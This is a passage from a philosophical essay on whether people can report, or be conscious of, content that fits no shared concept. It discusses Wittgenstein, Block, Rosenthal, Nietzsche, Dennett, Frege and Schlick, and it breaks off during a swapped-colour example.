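# Shared Concepts and the Limits of Verbal Report in Minds and Machines

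## Mental content, concepts and verbal reports

A verbal report is a statement that one is in a certain mental state or that the state has a certain content. Doctors rely on verbal reports of pain, psychologists on reports of what people saw or how they solved a problem, and everyone on reports in conversation. Philosophers disagree about what such reports leave out. Some hold that speakers can report only what fits concepts their listeners also have. A few add that whatever fits no such concept never becomes conscious. Others think a missing word is only a gap in vocabulary that somebody could fill. The dispute began with human experience but now also concerns language models, AI systems whose internal states researchers can measure and compare with what the systems write about them.

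Wittgenstein (1953) illustrates the problem with the aroma of coffee in remark 610 of *Philosophical Investigations*. He tells the reader to describe the aroma, then asks why nobody can do it. He asks whether we lack the words, and what the missing words would be for. He also asks where we get the idea that such a description must be possible, and whether anyone has ever felt the lack of one. At the end of the remark, he quotes the psychologist William James, "Our vocabulary is inadequate", and asks why we don't introduce a new one and what would have to be the case for us to be able to.

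Suppose Anna walks into a kitchen where coffee is brewing, and her brother, who has a cold, asks what she smells. The content of her experience is what it represents, namely that the room has a strong, slightly burnt odour. A concept is a reusable way of classifying things that can figure in many thoughts and inferences. With the concept *burnt*, Anna can think that the toast is burnt, that burnt coffee is bitter, and that she would rather have tea. Concepts can be reused in this way because they ignore differences between the things they classify. Levinson and Majid, in *Differential Ineffability and the Senses* (2014), borrow Friedrich Nietzsche's example of the word "leaf", which ignores the indefinitely many ways in which every leaf differs from every other.

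Anna and her brother both know what burnt things smell like, so "a bit burnt" belongs to their shared vocabulary, the concepts and words that a speaker and a listener both understand. If Anna roasted coffee for a living, she might have more precise words that her colleagues would understand but her brother would not. Either way, once she has said everything she can in words he understands, she still seems to have left out the particular aroma by which she could tell this coffee from yesterday's. That aroma may be nonconceptual content, which a state can have even if its bearer lacks the concepts needed to specify it.

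"Seems" is the right word because Wittgenstein questions this step. In the remark before the one about coffee, he warns that one can construct an "atmosphere" to attach to anything and then call it indescribable. Behavioural evidence is the best protection against that mistake. If Anna can reliably sort two coffees by smell, and nobody could sort them from her descriptions, then she has information that her descriptions omit, whatever one calls it.

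### Phenomenal and access consciousness

Saying that Anna is conscious of the smell can mean two things, which the philosopher Ned Block distinguished in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block admits that no definition of this avoids circularity, and gives examples instead, such as seeing, smelling and being in pain. A state is access-conscious, by contrast, if a representation of its content is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech.

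Those conditions are jointly sufficient, but Block does not require the one about speech, because he wants to allow for access-conscious states in chimpanzees and other animals without language. Reportability therefore has the least weight in the definition, although Block thinks it is often the best practical guide to whether a state is access-conscious. These two roles are easy to confuse, but using reports to find out what people are conscious of does not show that they are conscious only of what they can report.

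The word "rational" excludes blindsight. Damage to the primary visual cortex can leave a patient with a blind area in the visual field. When an experimenter flashes a line there, the patient reports seeing nothing, yet some of these patients can reliably guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal. Block does not count the guesses as access, since the patient cannot use the information as a premise until he has heard and believed his own guess. Block also imagines a "superblindsighter" who learns to prompt himself, so that knowledge of the line comes to mind without any visual experience. That would be access without phenomenal consciousness, though Block knew of no actual patient like this.

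Block illustrates the opposite combination with an everyday example. You are deep in conversation when, at noon, you realise that a deafening pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. On Block's account, you were phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but access-conscious of it only from noon. Someone who thinks that experience requires access would say that your ears registered the drill earlier, but you began to experience the noise only at noon. It is hard to see how your testimony could settle this, because any report you give of the earlier minutes comes after noon.

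### Expressing a state and reporting it

"It's raining" expresses a belief, while "I believe it's raining" reports one. In *Thought, consciousness, and the given*, Rosenthal (2025) locates the difference in their truth conditions. The first is true if it is raining, and the second is true if the speaker believes it is. Someone who mistakes a garden sprinkler for rain therefore says something false with "It's raining" but something true with "I believe it's raining". People hardly notice the difference in conversation because the two sentences are appropriate to say in nearly the same circumstances. Rosenthal remarks in *The mind and its expression* that if I ask about the weather and you answer "I think it's raining", I can't complain that you told me only about your thoughts.

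Anna, too, can either express what she has perceived or report that she perceives it. When she says "The coffee is burnt", she expresses what she has perceived, and she needs only the concepts of coffee and burning. When she says "It smells burnt to me", she is talking about herself, and she also needs a concept of smelling. A report therefore requires more concepts than an expression does. On Rosenthal's account, a sincere report of a thought expresses a higher-order thought that one has the original thought. An animal or a small child might show by its behaviour what it perceives but be unable to report that it perceives anything.

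### Three readings of the selectivity thesis

The selectivity thesis is the claim that only content expressible in shared vocabulary is available to report. It has at least three senses, and an argument for one often does not support the others.

Read as a truism, the claim is that a verbal report conveys only what its words convey. Anna's brother can learn no more from "a bit burnt" than those words tell him. This is nearly trivial, but not quite, because speakers can also communicate without words. Anna can wrinkle her nose, or wait a week and hold the cup under her brother's nose. The truism doesn't imply anything about the limits of Anna's mind.

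The *reporting reading* does make a claim about minds, namely that content which fits no shared concept exists and guides what people do, but that they cannot report it. Anna smells two pots of coffee, pours one away and keeps the other, but cannot say how they differed. Faces may be a better example than coffee. Most of us can recognise a face at once, but, as Levinson and Majid point out, we have all struggled to describe someone whom another person has to meet at the station. They argue that if this problem were easy to fix, the police or model agencies would have developed an expert vocabulary for it.

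On the *consciousness reading*, such content is not conscious at all. Anna would experience the coffee as strong, as burnt and as coffee, and her nose would register the rest without her experiencing it. The strength of this claim depends on the kind of consciousness meant. If it is about access consciousness, it implies that content without a shared concept cannot be used in reasoning or deliberate action, and Anna choosing between two pots looks like a counterexample. If it is about phenomenal consciousness, it conflicts with Block's view that an animal with no concept of a square can still consciously experience a square, though not *as* a square. A defender has to deny that the animal has this experience or show that it has a shared concept after all.

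Nobody in the debate needs to reject the truism. The positions divide over the other two readings:

- Nietzsche and Rosenthal accept versions of the consciousness reading, Rosenthal because a state becomes conscious through a higher-order thought, whose concepts people first acquire by making sense of public speech.
- Philosophers who think that people can communicate only the structure of experience, its pattern of likenesses and differences, accept the reporting reading for the qualities themselves and deny the consciousness reading.
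- Those who hold that experience is more finely grained than concepts deny the consciousness reading, and can go either way on reporting.
- Those who hold that speakers can find words for any content deny the reporting reading, except as a description of one language at one time.
- Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, equate ineffability with information lost in processing, so they deny the consciousness reading and turn the sharp limit of the reporting reading into a matter of degree.

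### Four reasons for silence

Someone may fail to mention a content because they lack a word for it, or the concept behind the word. But the content may also never have reached whatever system produces reports, or the speaker may have forgotten it, or they may have had it in mind and known the words but not said it. Only the first explanation directly supports the reporting reading, so the evidence has to rule out the others.

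English may really lack words for the qualities of smells. As Levinson and Majid note, "stinky" and "fragrant" express whether the speaker likes an odour, and "smells like a rose" names a source of the odour. Neither identifies a quality in the way "red" does. This may be partly because of how people learn words. Members of a community can share a word's meaning only if they have some access to what it stands for, and nobody has access to another person's sensations.

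Blindsight is different because the patient who says he saw nothing has the words "vertical" and "horizontal" and uses them correctly when he guesses. He lacks a route from the visual information to his reports. Blindsight is therefore good evidence that content can guide responses without being available to report, but it isn't evidence that missing concepts keep content out of reports. The same holds for the drill, since any English speaker would have had the words to say "there's a drill outside" at five to twelve.

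Much of what goes on in healthy people's minds also never gets reported. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed that people can report what passes through short-term memory. The intermediate steps of recognising something and the details of a practised movement generally leave no trace there. People also forget things they could have reported. For instance, they recall daydreams poorly unless they report them soon afterwards. Levinson and Majid suggest that people may have a related difficulty with odours and faces, in that they recognise them reliably when they meet them again but cannot call them to mind in their absence.

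Ericsson and Simon reviewed a line of experiments that shows how easily an experimenter can pick the wrong cause for a missing report. Participants learned to pair items A with items B, then B with C. Afterwards they learned to pair A with C faster than control groups did, presumably because B linked the two. In 1952 Bugelski and Scharlock questioned their participants informally at the end, found none who described using such a link, and inferred that it worked unconsciously. In 1966 Dean and Martin took participants back through the items as soon as they had learned the last list, and asked exactly what had come to mind at each one. A majority reported using at least one linking item, so much of the earlier failure to report probably came from vague questions. But when Dean and Martin gave one group ten extra rounds of practice, reports of linking items dropped. Ericsson and Simon's explanation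 is that the link had become automatic and no longer passed through short-term memory. Participants did not lack the vocabulary in either case, since the linking item was one they had already learned.

Other results are harder to assign to a single cause. In a study by Wilson from the mid-1970s, people who were learning to classify items wrote down the rule they were using and then sorted a test series. A week later they sorted the series again from their own written rules, and strangers sorted it from the same rules. The learners' new sorts agreed more closely with the strangers' than with their own originals, so the learners had known something that they did not write down, though the effect was modest and all the sorts agreed well. Wilson thought that the learners had trouble putting complicated hypotheses into words, since the gap appeared mainly midway through learning. Ericsson and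 Simon answered that the rules averaged about eight words, so perhaps the instructions had not drawn out everything the learners knew, and that the test items may have reminded them of earlier examples they had not recalled while writing. Three of the four causes therefore remain possible. Ericsson and Simon add that such gaps do not discredit what people do report, and they cite the psychologist Karl Duncker's view that a protocol is relatively reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits.

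### Weak and strong ineffability

Where the lack of a word really is the cause, the word may be missing from one language or from all of them. Levinson and Majid accordingly distinguish two degrees of ineffability, or resistance to being put into words. A sensation is *weakly* ineffable if one particular language cannot code it, though another may. Since languages grow, this holds only for a language at a given time. Their example is Pirahã, an Amazonian language. According to the linguist Daniel Everett, it has no words for numbers or colours, so "seven red tins" cannot be translated into it. A sensation is *strongly* ineffable if no language at all can code it. This definition leaves open whether "no language" covers all actual human languages, all possible human languages, or artificial and logical ones too, and whether they fail in principle or merely happen to.

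James's complaint about vocabulary is most naturally read as a claim of weak ineffability. Wittgenstein asks in reply what could remedy this lack of words. If nothing could, the aroma of coffee is strongly ineffable.

By Levinson and Majid's strict definition, a language codes a state of affairs or a sensation if and only if it contains an expression that is true exactly when that state of affairs or sensation obtains. English codes blue because "This is blue" is true exactly when the thing in question is blue. Yélî Dnye, a language of Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea, has no clear colour terms beyond white, red and black, and no word for "colour". To convey blue, a speaker has to say something like "it has the surface appearance similar to the shallow sea over sand". This conveys the colour but doesn't code it, because no convention fixes what the comparison means. The listener has to guess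 how shallow a sea the speaker has in mind, and might even take the remark to be about texture. Holding up a purple fruit and saying "it looks a bit like this" is just as ambiguous. Blue is therefore weakly ineffable in Yélî Dnye, although its speakers can talk about blue things with some success.

English speakers are in much the same position with the smell of coffee. "It smells of coffee" can mean that the odour comes from coffee, whatever it is like to smell it. It can also describe the experience itself, whatever caused it. Anna's brother can tell from the sentence what the experience is like because he remembers smelling coffee. Someone who has never smelled it would learn little beyond the source of the odour.

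The word "expressible" makes the selectivity thesis ambiguous in the same way. If only coding counts, a Yélî Dnye speaker cannot report that something looks blue and an English speaker cannot report how coffee smells, so the thesis rules out much that people tell each other every day. If conveying counts too, the thesis is easier to believe but much harder to test, because a speaker can use a well-chosen comparison to convey something of almost anything to a listener who has had similar experiences.

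## The view that states become conscious by being put into shared concepts

In 1887 Friedrich Nietzsche, in section 354 of *The Gay Science*, asked what consciousness is for if most of life goes on without it. His answer, which he admitted might be extravagant, was that human beings became conscious of their own states because they had to tell one another about them. He concluded that people become conscious only of what is average in themselves, since only that fits the signs they share. The argument has five steps:

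1. People could think, feel, want, remember and act without being conscious of it, and for the most part they do.
2. Consciousness therefore needs some other explanation, and the likeliest is that it grew out of the need to communicate. Early humans were in constant danger. To get help they had to make themselves understood, and for that each of them had to know what was troubling him.
3. People communicate by means of common signs, and conscious thinking takes place in these signs, above all in words.
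4. Common signs pick out what many people share and pass over what is peculiar to one of them.
5. So whatever becomes conscious takes the form of a common sign and loses what was individual about it.

Few people now dispute that much of mental life is unconscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes, for example, D.F., a patient with damage to both temporal lobes. She does no better than chance at identifying the angle of a slot, yet she posts a letter through it almost as well as anyone. But she cannot see the shape of a banana, and has to guess what it is from its colour and texture. She is much worse off for losing conscious sight of shapes, or whatever else the damage took away, so Nietzsche's phrase "basically superfluous" is too strong. His argument doesn't depend on that claim, however. If a large part of life runs unconsciously,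 it is fair to ask what the conscious part adds.

The first two steps also seem to contradict each other, because a trait that makes no difference to what people do cannot have spread by being useful. Mattia Riccardi, in *Nietzsche on the Superficiality of Consciousness*, takes Nietzsche to mean only that a mental state has the same effects whether or not its owner is conscious of it. On that reading the two steps can be reconciled, because awareness of a state can be useful even if it adds nothing to what the state does. Thirst sends a man to the river whether or not he knows he is thirsty, but he has to know it before he can ask somebody for water.

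Communication may not have been the original use of thoughts about one's own states. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry lists several other things a creature could do with such thoughts, such as learning when to distrust its eyes, correcting its own reasoning, or deceiving others. A solitary hunter would benefit from the first two. Nietzsche gave a different account a few years earlier, in section 26 of *Daybreak*, which Riccardi discusses in *Inner opacity*. In that account, an animal that hides or plays dead has to work out how it appears to other animals, and so learns to observe itself. This origin is also social, but the animal is trying to avoid being understood.

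### From origin to present nature

Even if consciousness arose from the need to communicate, it doesn't follow that it is still limited to what people can communicate. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm long before any of them flew. In *On the Genealogy of Morality*, also from 1887, Nietzsche warned that a thing's origin and its present use can be entirely different. He gives an example in section 354. Where people have needed to communicate for many generations, he writes, they build up more power of expression than they need, and artists and orators are the heirs who squander the surplus. If the power to express oneself can outgrow the need for it, consciousness presumably can too.

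But Nietzsche also argues from the present to the past. He takes it as a fact that conscious thinking occurs in words and infers from this where consciousness came from. Read this way, he doesn't commit the fallacy, but the origin story supports the conclusion much less. The conclusion now depends on whether conscious states take the form of common signs. That is plausible for silent deliberation, since people often catch themselves composing sentences, but it is not at all plausible for the aroma of coffee, and Nietzsche offers no separate argument for sensations. A reviewer of Paul Katsafanas's *The Nietzschean Self* in the journal *Ethics* (2017) noticed the same gap in a modern reconstruction of the argument. Even if all conscious *thinking* is in words, a conscious state might combine a thought in words with something that isn't in words.

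The last two steps have a smaller problem, which is that Nietzsche writes as if corruption, falsification and generalisation were the same thing. "A bit burnt" leaves out most of what Anna smells, but it is true, and she would be wrong only if she took it for a full description. Riccardi finds more genuine errors described in Nietzsche's other writings. One is that sentences such as "I want to leave" make it tempting to believe in an inner subject, the "I", which does the wanting and causes what follows. Another arises when a person is conscious of only some of the states in a causal chain. Suppose a woman has six unconscious states, each producing the next, and becomes conscious of only the third and the fifth. She will mistakenly suppose that the third led to the fifth by some conscious route. This is a serious error about her own mind, but it comes from the missing steps, and she would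 make it just as easily if her concepts were perfectly private and exact.

### Concepts, words and the unconscious

Interpreters disagree about how Nietzsche distinguished conscious states from unconscious ones. In *Nietzsche's Theory of Mind*, Katsafanas (2005) argued that, for Nietzsche, conscious states have conceptual content and unconscious states have nonconceptual content. He relies partly on a passage in *Beyond Good and Evil* where Nietzsche writes that we hardly ever see a tree exactly, with all its leaves and branches, because it is so much easier to imagine an approximate tree. On Katsafanas's reading, an unconscious perception can be sensitive to the details of this particular tree, whereas a conscious one is superficial because it presents the tree as an instance of the concept *tree*, which leaves out such details.

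Riccardi accepts that concepts cause the falsification, but he denies that they arrive only with consciousness. In the passage about the tree, Nietzsche says that the eye reproduces a familiar image more easily than it registers what is new. This happens before anyone is conscious of anything, and presumably it happens in dogs too. Elsewhere in the same book, Nietzsche calls concepts pictorial signs for sensations that often occur together. A stored visual template that an animal uses to recognise trees would count as a concept in this sense. Riccardi adds that Nietzsche had closely studied a book by the philosopher Otto Liebmann, who held that animals and small children judge and infer without words, and that even recognising an object is a primitive judgement.

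So Riccardi needs something narrower than concepts to distinguish conscious states, and he proposes socially mediated propositional form. On his account, a state becomes conscious when its owner redescribes it as something that "I" think, want or feel, using the psychological vocabulary she learned for making sense of other people. A vague agitation might become "I'm angry that he was late". The agitation may already have involved many concepts, including lateness, but its owner had not yet placed it in a public scheme of motives or attributed it to an "I".

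The texts support Riccardi here. A reviewer of the 2016 book in which Katsafanas developed his view pointed out in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* that section 354 mentions words but never says that consciousness is conceptual. The passage Katsafanas uses to link words to concepts says that words are signs *for* concepts, which suggests that one could have the concepts without the words. The reviewer also thinks that Nietzsche's explanations require unconscious concepts. In his account of morality, for example, people who cannot have something come to condemn it without realising why. It is hard to see how they could do that unless they unconsciously represented it as out of their reach.

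The critic reports three replies from Katsafanas. First, explanations of this type are contentious when Freud gives them. Second, some knowledge doesn't require concepts. For example, a billiard player can know how to make a shot without knowing any mechanics. Third, if an explanation does require a state with conceptual content, Nietzsche would call that state conscious. The critic dismisses this last reply as dogmatic, and it does make the thesis true by definition. A man's resentment would count as conscious simply because it involves concepts, even if he had never noticed it.

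In *Nietzschean Flourishing*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Katsafanas said that the labels "conscious" and "unconscious" don't really matter to him. He cares more that much of mental life cannot be put into words, or only in a distorted and generalised form. He appeals to the experience of struggling to put a feeling into words while seeing it carry you along. But someone who sees a feeling carrying them along is conscious of it in any ordinary sense. If this is what Nietzsche had in mind, he was defending something close to the reporting reading and should not be counted as a founder of the consciousness reading.

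### Consciousness or self-consciousness?

Riccardi thinks that by "consciousness" in section 354 Nietzsche means self-consciousness. Nietzsche calls it a mirror and describes it as knowing what one feels and thinks. Riccardi's reading offers a reply to the obvious objection that Nietzsche confuses being conscious with being conscious of oneself. On this reading, Nietzsche would agree that a cat needs no language to smell a sausage as somebody takes it out of the fridge, to use Riccardi's example, and that nobody needs a word for red to experience red. Human self-consciousness plausibly does depend on language, if only because it involves the use of "I". Animals have simpler forms of it, like the one in *Daybreak*.

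Riccardi's reading makes Nietzsche's claim easier to believe, but also narrower. If Nietzsche was writing only about self-consciousness, section 354 gives no reason to think that an aroma without a name goes unexperienced. Several scholars think Riccardi narrows the claim too much. Maudemarie Clark (2023), in *What Is Consciousness and Does Nietzsche Really Think It Is Unimportant?*, argues that Nietzsche wanted to explain why mental states became conscious at all, not just why people came to reflect on them. On Clark's reading, a conscious state is one that its owner knows from the inside and can therefore report without observation or inference. Max Minden Ribeiro (2025), in *Nietzsche's Kind of Consciousness*, finds no positive reason in Nietzsche to call any states conscious except those that refer to themselves in language. Riccardi has answered that Nietzsche is also committed to phenomenal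 consciousness. If Minden Ribeiro is right, Nietzsche does make the strong claim about consciousness, and the cat is a problem for him. If Riccardi is right, it isn't, and later philosophers who want to make the strong claim have to find their own argument for it.

### Other people's access to one's mind

Daniel Dennett suggested such an argument in 2015. When philosophers say that "we" have access to some of what goes on in our minds, they usually mean that each person has access to their own mind. Dennett proposed taking the "we" literally. On his proposal, because I have to make my mind intelligible to you, your access to it simplifies what I can access myself.

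Dennett's analogy comes from Rossel Island, whose language, Yélî Dnye, has no settled word for blue but is otherwise very complex. Levinson, who has studied it on the island, counts ninety speech sounds and thousands of inflected verb forms, and reports that hardly any adults who marry into the community ever learn it. He thinks languages grow more elaborate in isolation and lose their most difficult features when they have to serve strangers. The islanders are very isolated and have had few strangers to talk to. Dennett speculated that the language in which people describe their minds has instead gone through a long simplification, because people are all strangers to one another's minds and only descriptions that a stranger could learn have survived.

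Dennett found a similar thought in the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who wrote in 1987 that it matters a great deal to a person whether his mind is like other people's, though not whether his kidneys are. People predict one another by assuming that other minds resemble their own. Humphrey argued that the ways of picturing one's own brain activity that survived a long evolution were those that suited this purpose. Dennett also reported that the neuroscientist Chris Frith had remarked in conversation that consciousness has some of its features because everything in it has to be put in terms that people can readily communicate.

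These are three different claims, and the Rossel Island analogy supports none of them. It shows, at most, how a language becomes simpler. Frith's conclusion also requires that people be conscious only of what the simplified language can describe, which is the point in dispute. Humphrey explains why people might share a rough picture of the mind, and why it works, but a rough picture can be useful to someone who is also aware of much that it leaves out. Still, Dennett's version improves on Nietzsche's in one respect. He allows that the barrier people meet when they try to describe their experience shifts with training, and that this shift changes what they are conscious of. One can test that claim by teaching people new words and seeing whether anything besides their descriptions changes.

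Chrisantha Fernando, Dylan Banarse and Simon Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, use the social pressure instead to explain why people find consciousness so puzzling. This is the meta-problem, as distinct from the "hard problem" of why physical events give rise to experience. They think only humans want to be understood for its own sake. In their account, this desire drove people to invent gestures, pictures and words, and these external representations made access consciousness possible. But words convey far less than experience contains. People who long to be understood perfectly keep finding that they can't convey the rest, and they end up talking about "qualia", mysterious felt qualities that no description captures.

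Their most vivid evidence is a boy called Joseph, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described. Joseph was profoundly deaf and entered school at eleven with no language. He could not grasp the idea of a question and seemed to have no sense of the past. He also struck Sacks as painfully aware that something was missing, an impression Sacks had never had of any animal. Yet Joseph could draw and could learn tic-tac-toe. A player has to use what he sees on the board to choose his next move, and that looks like access consciousness in Block's sense, which does not require speech. Joseph's case may show that people need signs to reflect on their experience, but it does not show that they need signs to use it.

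Fernando and colleagues contrast him with apes, which can decline a memory test they expect to fail, or look for more information when they are unsure, but never invent a call or sign to convey what their uncertainty is like. This is awkward for Nietzsche because it suggests that an animal can keep track of its own states without any urge to tell others about them. He could answer that the tracking is unconscious. People sometimes seem to monitor their thoughts unconsciously, for instance when the solution to a problem comes to them hours after they stopped thinking about it.

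The three authors disagree with Dennett about phenomenal consciousness. He thinks that seeming to see pink is nothing more than judging that you see it. They hold that the judgement is necessary but leaves out most of the experience. They also concede that explaining why people talk about qualia neither proves nor disproves that there is a hard problem.

### Higher-order thoughts

Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, gives the fullest modern defence of the consciousness reading, and does so without relying on an origin story. He names Nietzsche as probably the first to develop a theory of this type, though he finds the basic idea already in Leibniz. His defence starts from what he takes to be the common-sense observation that nobody calls a mental state conscious if the person in it is wholly unaware of being in it. A theory of consciousness therefore has to explain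 what being aware of one's own mental state consists in.

Rosenthal's answer is that one is aware of a state by having a thought that one is in it. Suppose Anna is reading while her coffee starts to burn. She perceives the smell, and perhaps gets up and turns down the heat without noticing why. Her perception becomes conscious when she also has the thought that she is smelling something burnt. The theory needs two conditions. First, the thought must not seem to her to rest on an inference. If an analyst convinces a man that he wants to kill his boss, the man now has a thought about his desire, but that doesn't make the desire conscious. Second, the higher-order thought is not normally conscious itself. If it had to be, it would need a further thought directed at it, and so on without end. Such a further thought does occur when somebody introspects, which on this account is less common than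 simply being conscious.

The philosopher Fred Dretske attacked the starting point, arguing that you can have a conscious experience without being aware of having it. If you look carefully over two pictures that are identical except that one contains an extra spot, you may see every spot consciously and still not realise that the pictures differ. Defenders of Rosenthal's theory answered that you *are* aware of seeing the extra spot, but have missed the separate fact that it makes the pictures different. The reply seems right, and it shows how specific these thoughts have to be, since what you are conscious of depends on exactly what they represent you as seeing.

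A thought is made up of concepts, so a state can consciously appear to its owner only through the concepts in her higher-order thought. Rosenthal supports this with the example of a wine taster who, after taking a course, has experiences of wine unlike any she had before. Someone who studies classical music may likewise begin to hear the oboes and clarinets as separate sounds. Rosenthal thinks the new concepts change what these experiences are like by entering into thoughts about them. If concepts can do this, he finds it plausible that higher-order thoughts are the reason there is anything it is like to have an experience at all.

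Critics have objected that "oaky" describes the wine and "oboe" describes a sound, so neither is a concept of an experience. Learning these concepts may change perception itself, as when someone looking at an ambiguous drawing of a duck suddenly sees a rabbit. The wine example does not show whether this explanation is right or whether the concepts make the taster's states conscious. Nor does it show that a taster who has no concepts for a wine experiences nothing of it. At most, it shows that the concepts affect an experience she was already having. Experiments are needed to find out whether wine experts perceive more than novices or only describe it better.

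### Why conscious states are reportable

Someone who says "It smells burnt to me" reports a perception and expresses the thought that she has it. On Rosenthal's theory, this kind of thought makes a perception conscious. So anyone who can sincerely report a state, without inferring it from her own behaviour, already has the thought that makes it conscious. In blindsight the thought is absent, so the patient cannot report the perception in this way. Rosenthal therefore treats reportability as a reliable sign of consciousness in creatures that can talk, but he does not define consciousness as reportability, because a creature might have the thought and lack the words for it.

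If Rosenthal is right, the reporting reading and the consciousness reading nearly coincide, because the concepts that limit what Anna can say about her experience also determine how it appears to her. When she feels the words have left out the particular aroma, either she is wrong or her higher-order thought contains something her words do not.

Rosenthal can allow the second possibility, because he holds that these thoughts can specify one's states in very fine detail. They must, since a beginner who has never heard of tannin can tell two wines apart when she tastes them side by side. His quality-space theory describes sensory qualities by their similarities and differences, so the beginner can think of one wine as a little sharper than the other even if she has no name for either taste. But such a thought depends less on shared vocabulary. Everyone has the concept "sharper", but the taste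 she compares the wine to is in her mouth or her memory, so a listener who was not there could understand every word she says and still not know how the wine tasted.

### Thoughts that are wrong or about nothing

The thought and the state it describes are separate, so they might not match. You could have a sensation of red and the thought that you are seeing orange, or even have that thought with no sensation at all. Critics ask what your experience would be like in such cases.

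Rosenthal first replies that his theory doesn't predict that such cases occur, and that anyone who dislikes them could add a clause ruling them out. This seems evasive. His better reply is that people do get their own experiences wrong. In change blindness, a person looks straight at an object and fails to notice that it has changed. She thinks she sees the old feature while, according to some experiments, her visual system registers the new one. For Rosenthal, consciousness is how one's mental life appears to one, and appearances can be mistaken. He treats the thought with no target as an extreme case of this, in which a person has a conscious experience of red because it seems to her that she does.

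He gives the example of dental patients who feel pain in the chair although the relevant nerves are dead. Fright, noise and vibration lead them to think that they are in pain, and once somebody explains this to them, they feel only the vibration. But the patients may be vividly imagining a pain, or their expectation may produce a real one, much as expecting relief produces real relief in a patient who takes a placebo. In either case a sensory state would be present, so the thought alone would not explain the experience. Block adds that pain is awful, and that it is hard to see why merely *thinking* that one is in pain should be awful in the same way.

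Other higher-order theorists have retreated from this position. Rocco Gennaro, for example, holds that conscious experience requires both the thought and the sensation. That answers Block's objection, but it means the thought alone no longer determines what an experience is like. The sensation also contributes, and it may add something the thinker has no concept for.

### Animals and infants

The charge that Nietzsche mistook self-consciousness for consciousness can also be made against Rosenthal, because the higher-order thoughts in his theory always have the form "I am in such and such a state". He can reply that reflecting on oneself requires a further thought, which people seldom have, and that an ordinary higher-order thought needs only some minimal way of marking a state as one's own.

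But a higher-order thought still needs some concept of a mental state, which a newborn baby hardly seems to have. If only higher-order thoughts make pain conscious, a baby that screams when a nurse pricks its heel may not be consciously in pain. Peter Carruthers, who once defended a related theory on which a state need only be *available* to higher-order thought, accepted a similar conclusion about most animals. He has since given up higher-order theories. Many people would take the conclusion as a refutation, though how strongly they feel this is not evidence about babies. An unconscious pain could still make the baby scream and pull its foot away, so its behaviour alone cannot show whether the pain is conscious.

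Rosenthal prefers to say that the concepts can be much simpler than an adult's. A baby or a cat may be able to represent crudely that it is in a certain state without any grasp of what minds are. This is a reasonable defence of higher-order thoughts, but it weakens the claim about *shared* concepts, because a newborn cannot have learned its concept by making sense of public speech. If a thought built from such crude, private concepts can make a baby's pain conscious, an equally private thought could presumably make Anna conscious of an aroma that nobody has named.

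## The view that only the structure of experience can be communicated

Even if Anna is conscious of an unnamed aroma, she may be unable to tell anyone what it is like. The logician Gottlob Frege gave a general reason to expect this in section 26 of *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). He wrote that what is purely intuitive is not communicable. By "intuitive" he meant what a person pictures or senses, as opposed to what people can judge and put into words. His example was space. People cannot compare their pictures of space with one another, yet they all accept the same axioms of geometry, and must do so to find their way around.

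Frege imagined two beings who can picture only the facts that projective geometry deals with, such as whether three points lie on a line. Projective geometry ignores lengths and angles. If you exchange "point" and "plane" throughout one of its theorems about space, you get another theorem. For example, any two points determine a line, and any two planes determine the line where they meet. Suppose one being pictures a plane whenever the other pictures a point, and vice versa. They would agree on every theorem and never discover the difference. Frege concluded that "point" has the same objective meaning for both, as long as its meaning doesn't include what either of them pictures.

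Frege thought that colour words often describe qualities of objects rather than sensations. When somebody looks at snow in red light and says "it looks red, but it's white", the word "white" refers to a quality of the snow. Even a colour-blind man can talk about red and green, because he can learn which things are red and which are green from other people or from a physical experiment.

The geometrical example works only because of the symmetry. If swapping the words had made even one theorem false, the two beings could have discovered the difference by comparing theorems. So whether two people's experiences of colour could differ undetectably in the same way depends on whether colours have a similar symmetry, which Frege didn't discuss.

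### Schlick on what a sentence can convey

Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, gave the fullest argument for this view in "Form and Content", his 1932 lectures, collected in *Erkenntnistheoretische Schriften 1926–1936*. He had studied physics under Max Planck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moritz Schlick*, Planck held that we can know through science how things are related, but not what they are in themselves. Schlick applied a similar idea to everything anyone can say.

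Schlick starts from the fact that people understand sentences they have never met before. Anyone who understands "The ring is lying on the book" also understands "The book is lying on the ring", even if nobody has explained it to them. The words are the same, so the difference in meaning must come from their arrangement. It doesn't matter what the signs are made of. You could let each position of a chair stand for a letter and convey all of Shakespeare's plays by pushing the chair around the room. Schlick concludes that a sentence shares only an arrangement, which he calls structure, with the fact it expresses.

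Schlick then looks at a green leaf on his desk. He can say that its green is yellowish, bluer than the blotting paper and darker than something he saw yesterday, and a listener can check each of these statements. They place the colour among other colours, but they would not give a man born blind any idea of the green. Schlick calls what they leave out "content", but that word usually means what a state represents, so "the remainder" is a less confusing name. He says that you can name the remainder, but someone who has never experienced it learns nothing from the name.

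Schlick thinks that even a better description could not convey the content of an experience, because an expression repeats the structure of a fact in some other material. If it reproduced the material too, it would be a second specimen of the fact and no longer a description. When Anna holds the coffee under her brother's nose, she is, in Schlick's terms, transporting something, not expressing it. He therefore regards "content is inexpressible" as a tautology that needs no proof.

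But a definition can't show that anything satisfies it. If "content" means whatever descriptions leave out, we still need to show that they leave something out. Schlick's example of the blind man is persuasive here, but the blind man may lack an ability rather than a piece of information. Nobody learns to swim from a description either, but that doesn't mean swimming involves an inexpressible fact.

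Schlick is more convincing about what can be communicated. Suppose you want to communicate the number ten to a creature whose senses are utterly unlike ours. You find a stimulus it responds to and repeat it ten times. Even if each stimulus gives the creature two sensations, so that it feels twenty, Schlick argues that it will still understand ten, because its sensations always come in pairs and it will treat each pair as a unit.

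### Two people with swapped colours

Suppose that tomatoes have always looked to Anna's brother the way grass looks to Anna, and grass the way tomatoes look to her, with all the other colours moved to match. Suppose also that the two of them agree about which colours are alike. They learned their colour words from the same tomatoes and the same lawn, so both will sincerely say:

- "Ripe tomatoes are red."
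- "Orange is more like red than like green."
- "This scarf is a slightly yellower green than that one."
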